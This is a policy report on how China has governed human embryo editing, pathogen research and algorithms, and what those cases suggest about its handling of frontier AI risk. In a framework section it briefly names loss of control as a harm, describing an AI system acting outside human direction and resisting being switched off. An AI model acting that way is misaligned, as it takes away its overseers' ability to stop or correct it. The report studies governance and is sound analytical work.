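# What China's past governance of controversial technologies suggests about how it will handle AI risk

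## How does China make rules for new technologies, and what can past cases tell us?

China governs new technologies through Communist Party directives, national laws, ministry rules and technical standards. In the past decade, its authorities have used these to regulate several technologies that alarmed people at home or abroad, including human embryo editing, research on dangerous pathogens, algorithms that choose what people see online, and chatbots. They must now decide how to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose abilities and dangers are the least well understood. Chinese developers are the main rivals of American ones, so what Beijing lets them build matters well beyond China. The earlier cases are some of the best evidence of how it will decide, but interpreting them requires knowing who makes rules in China and how much force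 each kind of rule has.

### Who decides

The Party directs the government at every level, and the two overlap so much that writers on China often refer to their institutions together as the party-state, as Sheehan (2024) does in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. The top leaders are Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Below them, senior officials from many agencies sit on Party commissions that settle policy for a whole field. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission does this for the internet and the Central Science and Technology Commission for research.

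The State Council, led by the premier, is the government's cabinet. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee passes most laws between those sessions and also ratifies treaties. According to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), on 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi has promoted the organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai.

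The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written most of China's AI rules. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the government set up in 2011, inside the propaganda system, to police online content. A 2018 reorganisation placed it under the Party's Central Committee, where it also serves, under a second name, as the general office of the Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The CAC issues rules and fines companies as a ministry would, but unlike most ministries it publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure.

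The other agencies that recur in these cases have narrower responsibilities. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has led much of the work on research ethics. The National Health Commission, the health ministry, supervises hospitals and medical research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy and plays a large part in setting technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, steers investment and infrastructure, and its influence over AI has grown. In November 2026, an NDRC official announced that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

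Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the prospects for US-China talks, finds that no Chinese institution both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority across the fields they affect. It attributes this partly to Xi's practice of dividing portfolios among senior leaders. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees innovation policy and the national science agenda, while Cai Qi, effectively Xi's chief of staff, has a direct channel to the CAC. Arguments for growth and warnings of danger may therefore reach the top through different officials.

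### The ladder of instruments

Chinese rules are ranked, and a rule's rank determines who can make it and what it can require. The Legislation Law sets the order of the top three ranks (English text in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Standards and guidelines fall outside that ranking.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; outranks everything below it | Cybersecurity Law (2016), with an AI clause since its 2025 amendment |
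| State Council regulation | The State Council, over the premier's signature | Binding; outranks departmental rules | Regulations on Network Data Security Management (2024) |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding, but needs a basis in a higher instrument | Provisions on recommendation algorithms (2021) |
| National standard | The standards authorities; for AI, mostly through the cybersecurity committee TC260 | Often voluntary on paper | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
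| Non-binding guideline | A ministry, an expert committee or a standards body | None in law | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (2021) |

Under the Legislation Law, a government department's rules may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. When a matter falls under several departments, they must issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. This helps explain why several agencies sign Chinese AI rules. The CAC alone published the draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, but by December the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator had also signed the final text. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, adds a more political reason: co-signing gives rival ministries a stake in the rule and brings in their enforcement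 powers.

Higher-ranking rules tend to take longer to make. The algorithm rule went from public draft to signature in four months, while the State Council regulation on network data, which the CAC also drafted, took nearly three years from its draft of November 2021. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a general AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear that year or the next. In May 2026 the law was still an item in the annual plans. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council promised to speed it up. The NPC Standing Committee's plan, quoted in 李's interview with two legal scholars, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), is more guarded. Under it, the relevant bodies are to do research and drafting, with no date set for debate. Caixin wrote in November that China still had no dedicated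 national AI law.

Some of that delay is deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the two scholars 李 presents, describes a strategy of first making small, fast and flexible rules for particular uses, then passing a general law once officials understand the technology and have enough experience regulating it. The legislature can move quickly when it needs to. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the 2023 amendments to the Legislation Law direct the Standing Committee to prioritize "emerging" fields, which include AI, and allow it to pass a bill after a single review in an emergency. The absence of a frontier AI law therefore suggests that the leadership has not yet wanted one urgently enough.

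Lower-ranked rules can constrain companies more than their rank suggests. The example in the table, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), carries the prefix GB/T, which marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction states that it supports the filing and registration of generative AI services that can shape public opinion. Companies must file such services with the CAC before launch, so a developer that ignores the standard risks having its filing rejected.

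### Speeches and statutes

In a 2018 speech, Xi said that China must ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The phrase created no legal duty, but it set the goal for every official working on AI. Sheehan writes that Xi sets the direction of AI policy and leaves the details to others, but is also the final backstop, so no agency will make a decision that plainly contradicts his wishes. Officials' careers depend on the Party, and Chinese courts do not overrule its leadership. As a result, a remark by Xi can prompt several ministries to draft rules, and a law can go unenforced if the leadership has lost interest in it.

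Party documents can signal which rules are coming. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued a five-year outline on building a society under the rule of law, the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A binding rule on recommendation algorithms followed within thirteen months. Sheehan shows that when prominent state newspapers take up a problem, lower-level regulators often turn their attention to it too, and companies adjust before any rule exists.

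Chinese regulators sometimes act first and establish the legal basis later. On 2 July 2021, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange. According to DigiChina, the law at the time did not appear to require a review for that kind of share sale. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft rule that would require one. A year later, it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

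Xi does not decide everything. He intervened personally in the "zero-COVID" lockdowns and in the cancelled share offering of the finance company Ant Group, but Sheehan finds no sign that he did so in the AI rules up to 2023. Many of those rules' provisions came from scholars and think tanks. Statutes alone are not enough to forecast Chinese policy, because developers are restricted even without an AI law, and a strongly worded law might not be enforced.

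### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in guarding against attack or subversion, so translators have to choose. The Chinese drafters of the generative AI standard used "security requirements" in its English title, but the American research centre that translated it chose "safety" because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. China's Biosecurity Law also uses the word in both senses, covering both the leak of a microbe from a laboratory and its theft.

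The ambiguity matters because *anquan* also covers the security of the political order. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the generative AI standard's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", a heading that includes undermining national unity. It concludes that the Chinese authorities put political security first when they talk about AI safety. It disputes a more hopeful view, which it attributes to Matt Sheehan and his Carnegie Endowment colleague Scott Singer, that Chinese policy documents have begun to use the word for catastrophic dangers as well. Singer cites a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. China Media Project replies that ten of those companies also helped write the standard.

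A company can worry about both censorship rules and losing control of its models, and officials can use a word as broad as *anquan* to cover new dangers as well as old ones. A promise of AI *anquan* is therefore uninformative until one sees which dangers the document making it lists and what it requires anyone to do about them.

This report distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI. The first is harmful or forbidden content, where a model produces text or images that break the law, deceive people, or violate the party-state's political limits. The second is misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, where a person uses a model to help make a pathogen or break into a power grid. The third is loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Chinese officials have acknowledged all three on paper, and TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance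 Framework names both weapons misuse and loss of control.

However, the tools needed for each harm differ a great deal. The generative AI standard requires that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks. That threshold is workable for offensive or politically unwelcome text, because one bad answer does limited damage. It is poorly suited to instructions for building a biological weapon, where a single accurate answer might be enough, and it does not measure whether a system would resist being switched off. The CAC has gained staff, filing systems and inspection routines from regulating content, but these may not help with the other two harms.

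### What to ask of each case

There are two predictions to assess. The first is that China will be willing to place binding limits on its own most capable AI models to prevent weapons misuse or loss of control, even where the limits slow its developers down. The second is that it will be willing to accept commitments with other states, above all the United States, that restrict its own conduct. Either could prove true without the other. A government may restrain its companies for its own reasons and still refuse to let foreigners inspect the result. It may also sign many agreements that do little to restrain it. The ratification of November 2026 is therefore weak evidence for the second prediction, because joining an organisation that China proposed and will host is much easier than accepting a limit.

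The same seven questions go to every case.

- What triggered action? A record of moving only after a public scandal would be worrying for dangers whose first instance could be the worst.
- How long did it take? The first official reaction and the first binding rule can be years apart, so both dates count.
- What did the authorities forbid? An outright ban differs from a licence, and a licence from a duty to register.
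- Did the rules reach research, or only products on sale? Some of the dangers of frontier AI could arise inside a laboratory before any release.
- Who enforced them, and against whom?
- What did the restriction cost the economy? A ban on something with no market shows less resolve than a limit on an industry that the leadership wants to grow.
- Did foreign opinion matter, either as pressure or as a source of ideas?

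There are too few cases to support a statistical inference, and they are not independent, because Chinese regulators learn from each case and reuse what they have built. This reuse also makes the cases worth studying. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview with the two scholars, attributes China's current methods for governing AI to the tools officials developed while regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. If the next rules rely on the same tools, past cases should help predict them. They will help less if agencies with different tools take over frontier AI, and Sheehan already doubted in 2023 that the CAC, which mainly regulates online content, could keep the lead once regulators turned to frontier research.

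## What did China do after the gene-edited babies of 2018?

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. Scientific bodies around the world had warned against attempting a pregnancy with heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that passes to later generations. A Chinese court jailed He thirteen months after his announcement, and the legislature made the act a specific crime a year later. A full regulation on experimental treatments came into force only in May 2026. In the meantime the government built a national system of ethics committees for sensitive research that now covers AI.

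### The experiment and the trial

He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene called CCR5. Immune cells use this gene to make a protein that HIV needs in order to infect them, and people who are missing a particular 32 letters from both copies of the gene resist the virus. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, describe how He found his subjects through a volunteer group for people with HIV. He chose couples in which the man had the virus and the woman did not. The consent form called the project AIDS vaccine research. His team washed the men's sperm before in vitro fertilisation, but he did not tell the couples that this step alone prevents infection. Neither twin got the intended deletion, and the editing also changed their DNA elsewhere.

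He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube on 25 November 2018, then disclosed another pregnancy at a genome editing summit in Hong Kong. People's Daily Online first hailed the births as "a historical breakthrough", but deleted the article as details emerged and condemnation spread around the world. The article suggests that editors at the Party's newspaper did not recognise the experiment as a breach of Chinese rules. He had reason to expect praise, because the central government had picked him for its Thousand Talents programme and state television had featured him in a 2017 series on Chinese achievements in science.

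Chinese scientists were quicker to see the problem. On the day the news broke, 122 of them signed a condemnation, and hundreds more followed within days, according to *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019) by the bioethicists Qiu Renzong, Lei Ruipeng and Zhai Xiaomei.

In January 2019, eight weeks after the announcement, investigators from Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen reported that He Jiankui had secretly begun assembling a team in June 2016. From March 2017, they found, he had used forged ethics approval papers to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in their place.

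On 30 December 2019, a district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to *China Focus* (2019) from the state news agency Xinhua. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institute in Guangdong, received two years in prison and, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers*, a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. The court held the trial behind closed doors, according to a New York Times story summarised in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, so the public knows the evidence only from official accounts. Those accounts confirmed that a third edited child had been born.

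Prosecutors had few laws they could use. The charge, illegal medical practice, covers treating patients without a doctor's qualification. According to China Daily's account of the judgment, the court also found that the three had deliberately broken national rules on research and medicine and had acted unethically, but the conviction still depended on their lack of qualifications. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might have escaped the charge.

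### Rules without penalties

China had already prohibited the experiment in its guidelines for embryonic stem cell research, which the science and health ministries issued in 2003. The guidelines barred anyone from implanting a genetically modified embryo in a woman or growing a research embryo for more than 14 days. However, Chen and colleagues class them as non-binding, and by specialists' accounts, a scientist risked little by ignoring them. *Human Genome Editing After the “CRISPR Babies”* (Wang, Shang and Zhang, 2022) describes mild sanctions and lax enforcement, whereas Qiu, Lei and Zhai write that Chinese research rules of that generation specified no penalties at all.

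The review procedure was also weak. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) points out that a researcher who wanted to run a gene-editing trial needed approval only from a local institution's ethics committee. No provincial or national body had to look at the project, so one forged certificate was enough to get through the review.

Health officials had received a warning two years earlier. In 2016 a 21-year-old student, Wei Zexi, died after his family paid more than 200,000 yuan for an experimental cancer treatment at a hospital of the armed police in Beijing. Wei had found the hospital at the top of the results on Baidu, China's main search engine. The health ministry immediately suspended all unapproved uses of the riskiest class of medical techniques, but its revised policy also made hospitals responsible for managing the techniques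 of this kind that they provided. Chen and colleagues explain this as a way to make treatments easier to track, and note that several developed countries do the same. But the policy left hospitals supervising themselves when He Jiankui was recruiting couples.

### Seven years of legislation

Four instruments now bear directly on heritable editing. They differ a great deal in force.

| Instrument | Date | What it covers | Penalty |
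|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, article 1009 | Passed May 2020 | All research and medical work on human genes and embryos | Civil liability |
| Criminal Law, article 336 as amended | December 2020 | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo | A fine, or up to three years in prison; three to seven years in especially serious cases |
| Ethical guidelines on human genome editing | July 2024 | All clinical research on heritable editing | None in law |
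| State Council Order 818 | Issued September 2025, in force 1 May 2026 | Clinical research on any prohibited new medical technique | For institutions, 1–10 million yuan or 10–20 times the illegal gains; for individuals, up to 200,000 yuan and a ban of ten years to life |

The Civil Code provision is the vaguest. It requires work on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and state regulations, and not to endanger health, violate morality or damage the public interest. It adds no new prohibition, but Wang and colleagues think it gives people a firmer basis for suing when a researcher breaks some other rule, such as one on informed consent.

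The criminal amendment closes the gap that the trial exposed. It applies to anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, whether or not the offender is a qualified doctor, and prosecutors need not show a breach of any other regulation. The circumstances must be "serious", and judges decide what that means. The maximum sentence is seven years, more than twice what He Jiankui received. Wang and colleagues remark that the drafters singled out a few specific acts and avoided the harder job of separating acceptable from unacceptable uses of genome editing. Editing an embryo in the laboratory is not a crime under the amendment if nobody implants it.

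Other measures from these years affected gene editing less directly. A 2019 State Council regulation on human genetic resources governs who may collect, store, use and export samples and genetic data from people in China. The scandal helped prompt the drafting of the Biosecurity Law of October 2020, which requires biotechnology research to conform to ethical principles. The health ministry also rewrote its rules on the ethical review of research involving people, extending them from biomedicine to the life sciences more widely. It issued a draft in 2021 and the final version in 2023.

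The 2024 guidelines contain the plainest prohibition. The science ministry released them on 8 July 2024, according to Interesse's *China’s New Ethical Guidelines for Human Genome Editing Research*. *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024), from the Genetic Literacy Project, quotes them as saying that clinical research on heritable editing is "irresponsible and not permitted". Before it could be allowed, researchers would need to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives and resolve the safety problems, and society would have to reach a broad consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*. Zhai, one of the guidelines' main authors, told a Chinese interviewer that the aim was to "leave an opening" for such research in future. According to a commentary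 in BioNews, a British publication on genetics, which quotes the remark, the document as a whole marks a turn towards promoting the field, after several years in which Chinese researchers had found genome editing politically sensitive.

Order 818 took the longest. The health ministry published a draft in early 2019, a few months after He's announcement, but the premier did not sign the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) until September 2025. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, observes in a 2025 commentary that over those six years the government refined its rules on drugs while its rules on medical techniques fell behind.

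The regulation bans heritable editing through two articles, without naming it. Article 8 counts as clinical research any work on human eggs, sperm or embryos that are later implanted in a person. Article 9 forbids clinical research on techniques that raise major ethical problems or that are prohibited by laws, regulations or "relevant provisions issued by the state". The 2024 guidelines could well count as such a provision, in which case they are now backed by heavy penalties, although they contain none themselves. The same wording means that officials could relax this part of the ban without amending the regulation, although the Criminal Law would still be an obstacle. The drafters seem to have considered that possibility, because Article 22 requires hospitals to keep trial records for 30 years, and permanently where the research involves offspring.

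For techniques that are not prohibited, the final text is in one respect looser than the 2019 draft. Peng and colleagues explain that the draft would have required government approval before clinical research began and placed gene editing in the highest of three risk classes. Under Order 818, a hospital's own academic and ethics committees approve the trial, and the hospital notifies the health ministry within five working days. The ministry then has experts assess the trial. It may suspend a trial that carries risks and must end one that carries major risks. Its prior approval is required only before a technique becomes routine treatment. It must decide within 20 working days, excluding the experts' assessment time, and must give priority to treatments for deadly diseases that have no other remedy. *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game*, a commentary from Sun Yat-sen University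 in Guangzhou, praises this mixture of "red lines" and "green lights".

The health ministry was still issuing detailed rules as the regulation took effect. In April 2026 it published draft rules for approving routine use, partly to stop institutions from profiting from experimental treatment, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). The final version has 26 articles and applied from 1 May, according to Lexis China's *NHC Issues the Work Rules for the Approval of Clinical Translational Application* (2026).

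### What the new rules leave open

Private funding was the obvious worry after 2018. He Jiankui owned or held large stakes in at least seven biotechnology companies, which investors and the government had helped to fund. Some of the sanctions that Chinese research policy relies on, such as recovering a grant or barring someone from state-funded projects, would have little effect on a scientist with private backers.

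Order 818 addresses much of this where patients are involved. It applies regardless of who pays, requires proof of the source of funding, and limits trials to top-grade hospitals. But it covers embryo research only at the point of implantation. A company that edits embryos in a dish without implanting them falls under the 2023 general ethics review rules, which cover private firms but set no scale of fines. The weaker rules therefore apply to laboratory work, where someone would develop a usable technique and where outsiders would find it hardest to see what is happening. Peng and colleagues make the related point that regulators know much less than researchers do, and that a researcher can simply avoid review.

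Military hospitals are another weak point in oversight. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these hospitals were not subject to even the modest controls on civilian hospitals. Order 818 covers them, but leaves their supervision to departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The regulation also applies only to work inside China, and it allowed trials already under way to continue if the hospital registered them within a month.

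He Jiankui returned to research after serving his sentence. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that he opened a new laboratory, turned from embryos to gene therapy for patients, and was recruiting people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a wasting disease. It treats his return as part of a longstanding weakness in enforcement. He would now find it difficult to lead a clinical trial under Order 818, because the principal investigator must be a qualified doctor with a senior title and a good research record, and must work mainly at the hospital concerned. His company could still sponsor a trial that somebody else leads. The regulation also leaves trials for developing new drugs to the drug laws.

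### One offender or a system?

There is a good case that China dealt with the affair firmly. Investigators finished their work in eight weeks. He Jiankui went to prison and paid a large fine, although he had given China the kind of scientific first its leaders usually reward. The new crime then removed any doubt about whether a qualified doctor could be punished. Peng and colleagues, who include the leading stem cell scientist Zhou Qi, believe the government's whole approach to biotechnology has been moving from permissiveness towards precaution. In 2021, Chen and colleagues knew of no other case of the same kind.

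The same paper is much more critical of the official explanation. It draws on the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie, who argued that blaming He alone excuses his university and other authorities. China had made biomedicine a national priority. It required universities to report each year on how well they turned research into economic growth, and it praised scientists who overtook the West. On this view, He Jiankui was an extreme product of these incentives, and imprisoning him did nothing to change them. The deleted article and the closed trial also spared officials some awkward questions about who had supported him.

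I find it hard to choose between these readings, because they mostly concern different things.

The prosecution is evidence that the authorities will punish a scientist who embarrasses the country, and the long wait for Order 818 suggests that fixing the system became less urgent once the embarrassment faded. Part of the failure also lay outside China. He Jiankui had told a number of scientists about his plans, most of them abroad, and none of them alerted the public or the wider profession. Chen and colleagues think that earlier disclosure could have prevented at least one of the pregnancies.

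Beijing could also condemn He and ban heritable editing without giving up anything it wanted. Heritable editing had no lawful market, and the government went on promoting the rest of gene editing. By December 2018 Chinese applicants had 858 public patent applications involving CRISPR, compared with 872 from the United States. In a survey published in 2019 by a laboratory at Sun Yat-sen University, more than 60 per cent of the Chinese public supported genome editing to treat illness, and a similar share wanted the government to fund it.

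Within months, the Chinese bioethicists Qiu, Lei and Zhai proposed a programme of reforms. They argued that China had been regulating gene editing as if it were a familiar technology, allowing experiments first and dealing with problems later. They wanted ethical inquiry and provisional rules to come before any project. They also called for real penalties, and for researchers to publish early results, including failures. He Jiankui had claimed a large number of animal experiments but published none of them, so nobody knew where his work was heading. The bioethicists wrote that self-regulation by scientists was necessary but not enough, because scientists who stand to gain fame and money deceive themselves as easily as anyone else. They also rejected the excuse that Chinese culture is incompatible with international ethical standards.

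The government adopted some of what the Chinese experts recommended. Its 2022 policy lists "ethics first" as the first requirement, and Order 818 includes the penalties. It did not adopt their proposal that institutional, provincial or municipal, and national committees each approve a project before it starts. The experts had also warned that no generic regulation could suit every new biotechnology, but Order 818 is one. They had real influence on the principles, but less on who could block a project.

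### From embryos to algorithms

In July 2019 China's leadership approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, which formed that October. It guides and coordinates policy but does not review individual projects. BioNews reports that in 2023 the committee lost its administrative role as a coordinating body under the State Council and became an academic expert committee.

The main policy document is the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). It requires organisations working in AI, the life sciences and medicine to set up ethics committees, and calls for a national list of high-risk research. The scandal over gene-edited babies thus led to a policy for science in general, which covered AI developers even though they had had no comparable scandal.

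The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which nine other bodies co-signed, set out a procedure for applying the policy from 1 December 2023. Researchers whose projects may raise ethical risks apply to their own organisation's ethics committee. The committee needs at least seven members, including outsiders and people with a background in ethics or law. It normally has 30 days to decide, and approval requires two-thirds of the members present. It must check on approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them.

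Seven kinds of project need a second review. After the organisation's committee has approved one of these, the provincial government or the responsible ministry convenes a panel of at least five outside experts, and two-thirds of the panel must agree. The list includes:

- basic research that alters the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos;
- the creation of new species with a major effect on health, values or the environment;
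- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The remaining entries cover human stem cells in animal embryos, clinical studies of brain implants, and systems that merge people with machines. An organisation therefore has to pass two reviews to edit embryos without implanting them or to build certain kinds of AI. In both cases, the requirement applies during development. This is a significant exception, because most of China's AI rules take effect when a company offers a service to the public.

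On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued separate trial measures for AI, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates. Under these measures, committees must examine, among other things, whether a system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can control it and intervene. The measures keep the second review for the three AI-related entries on the 2023 list. Smaller organisations may send their projects to an outside service centre instead of running their own committee. An official explanation in China Electronics News describes these services partly as a way to lower compliance costs for small companies.

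These measures cover the three harms from AI very unevenly. The entry on public opinion concerns content and its political effects. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the reviews as a check that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. The entry on autonomous systems comes closest to loss of control, but it covers only systems meant for hazardous settings, so a general-purpose model still in training might not qualify. No entry mentions models that could help someone build a weapon. When the industry ministry launched a pilot programme for the reviews in May, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks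 that prompted it.

Article 26 contains a large exemption from the second review. It covers projects that already fall under the registration or filing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, if those rules include ethical requirements. The most capable chatbots are the most likely to need such a filing, so the exemption could replace an outside check during their development with the internet regulator's check before launch, which focuses on content. A model that a company used only internally would have no filing, so the second review should still apply to it if it fits one of the three entries.

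### Do the reviews stop anything?

Geopolitechs likens the new AI procedure to the continuing oversight of drugs and medical research. Medical research also provides the most evidence of how such reviews work in China, and much of it is discouraging. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which ethics committees lacked experience, came under pressure from the authorities or existed only as a formality. Peng and colleagues judged in 2022 that the requirement for review existed "in name only", because the law gave committees no authority of their own and the punishment for ignoring them could be too light. They also thought it unreasonable to expect the committee of a single hospital or university to settle questions as large as embryo editing.

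A recent death has made these criticisms more pressing. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). The treatment was meant to change only her own cells, so it was not heritable editing. Yang (2026) reports in *Chinese scientist faces probe after girl dies ‘after experimental gene therapy’* that the hospital in Shanghai had approved it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University confirmed in July 2026 that it was investigating, after an outside report alleged the death. McCarthy (2026), in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, describes the scientist in charge as a leading expert.

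In November the authorities dismissed two researchers and disciplined several others after a child died in a gene-editing trial. Investigators found that the team had failed to flag warning signs from a primate safety study and had left the death out of its published paper, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Unlike He Jiankui, who forged his approval, this team had a real one, but it did not protect the child. As in 2018, serious punishment followed publicity. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) argues that regulation alone will not fix the conditions behind such cases.

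Order 818 was not yet in force when the girl died. It now requires a hospital to suspend a trial after a severe adverse reaction, have its ethics committee decide whether to continue, and report to the health ministry within five working days. A hospital that fails to report faces only an order to correct the omission and, if it still does not comply, a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan. Hiding trial records carries a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan and a two-year research ban for those responsible. The regulation also offers rewards to whistleblowers and requires the ministry to publish a list of registered trials, which should help outsiders notice when something goes wrong.

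AI reviews have fewer of these supports. The 2026 measures set no fines and refer to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, for penalties. Organisations must register their committees and any project on the second-review list on a government platform, and submit a report to it every year. Neither these measures nor the 2023 ones require anyone to publish how many projects a committee has refused or changed. An AI company's committee may well be stopping dangerous work, but outsiders have no routine way to find out. Its members are also reviewing the plans of the organisation that appointed them.

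## Why did China pass a Biosecurity Law, and how has it worked?

The Biosecurity Law of October 2020 is China's general law on biological dangers. It covers epidemics, pathogen laboratories, biotechnology research, biological weapons, invasive species and the genetic material of the Chinese population. The legislature began work on it before the first COVID-19 cases, though many people associate it with the pandemic. Unlike most of China's AI rules, it applies to research that has no product yet, so it is useful evidence of how the party-state regulates dangerous laboratory work.

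### Before the pandemic

The State Council issued China's main regulation on pathogen laboratories in November 2004, after SARS leaked from a laboratory in Beijing. Early that year, less than a year after China had contained the epidemic, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught the virus at work in separate incidents. Seven other people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died. *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2022) finds that the epidemic and the leak together sped up the regulation. The regulation classifies microbes by danger and laboratories by level of protection, and a list issued in 2006 sets the level required for each kind of experiment. China had a binding rule within about seven months of the leak, compared with almost seven years between He Jiankui's announcement and Order 818.

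A much larger leak happened in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province, in July and August 2019. A state-owned plant used expired disinfectant while making brucellosis vaccine for livestock, and live bacteria escaped in its waste gas. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and nearby neighbourhoods. Brucellosis rarely kills people, but it can leave them chronically ill. Two students at the institute tested positive on 28 November, and by 25 December screening had found antibodies in 181 students and staff, only one of whom had symptoms. According to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*, 10,528 nearby residents had tested positive by the end of November 2020, and 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* calls the Lanzhou outbreak the largest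 and longest laboratory-origin outbreak on record.

The Lanzhou infections came to light too late to have prompted the law. The first draft reached the NPC Standing Committee on 21 October 2019, five weeks before the students tested positive, and Xinhua's *China starts making biosecurity law* (2019) already lists laboratory safety among its eight subjects. The official reports on the bill discuss COVID-19 at length but never mention Lanzhou. However, the final text extends the laboratory rules to factories that handle pathogens, which would cover a plant like the one in Lanzhou.

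The idea of a biosecurity law predates the gene-editing scandal. The drafting record in the National People's Congress' *2020 Biosecurity Law Gazette* (2020) lists twelve motions from deputies asking for one, five from the legislature that sat from 2013 to 2018 and seven from the first two sessions of the next. According to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the Standing Committee's five-year plan placed the law in Category III, which is for bills that need more study. The plan dates from September 2018, two months before the scandal broke.

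The scandal probably helped make the bill a higher priority. It was on the legislature's annual plan for 2019, and the legislature's chairman, Li Zhanshu, led a meeting about it that July. In October, the chairman of the committee that drafted the bill told legislators that it included criminal penalties because existing law had none for recent cases of biotechnology misuse. He did not name He Jiankui, but it is hard to think of another case he could have meant. He also said that Xi had already asked for faster legislation.

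Xi's better-known call came on 14 February 2020, three weeks after the Wuhan lockdown began, when he told a Party reform commission to make biosecurity part of national security and to speed up the law. According to China Policy's *Xi Jinping*, the bill had received little discussion before then, most of it about new dangers such as the misuse of biotechnology. The Standing Committee gave the bill its second reading in April and passed it on 17 October, a year after the first reading. The law took effect on 15 April 2021.

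COVID-19 also changed the law's content. The April draft added active disease surveillance, early warnings, a ban on concealing outbreaks and a duty to trace their source. Its drafters said they were responding to problems the pandemic had exposed. The draft also strengthened the rules on laboratories and removed the criminal penalties, which the legislature dealt with in the Criminal Law instead.

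The ethics provisions became weaker. The first draft treated any biotechnology research that violated ethics as a threat to biosecurity. Some legislators and agencies objected that ethics and safety were separate matters, and the final law requires ethics review only for clinical research on new medical techniques.

### From a sick patient to the top leadership

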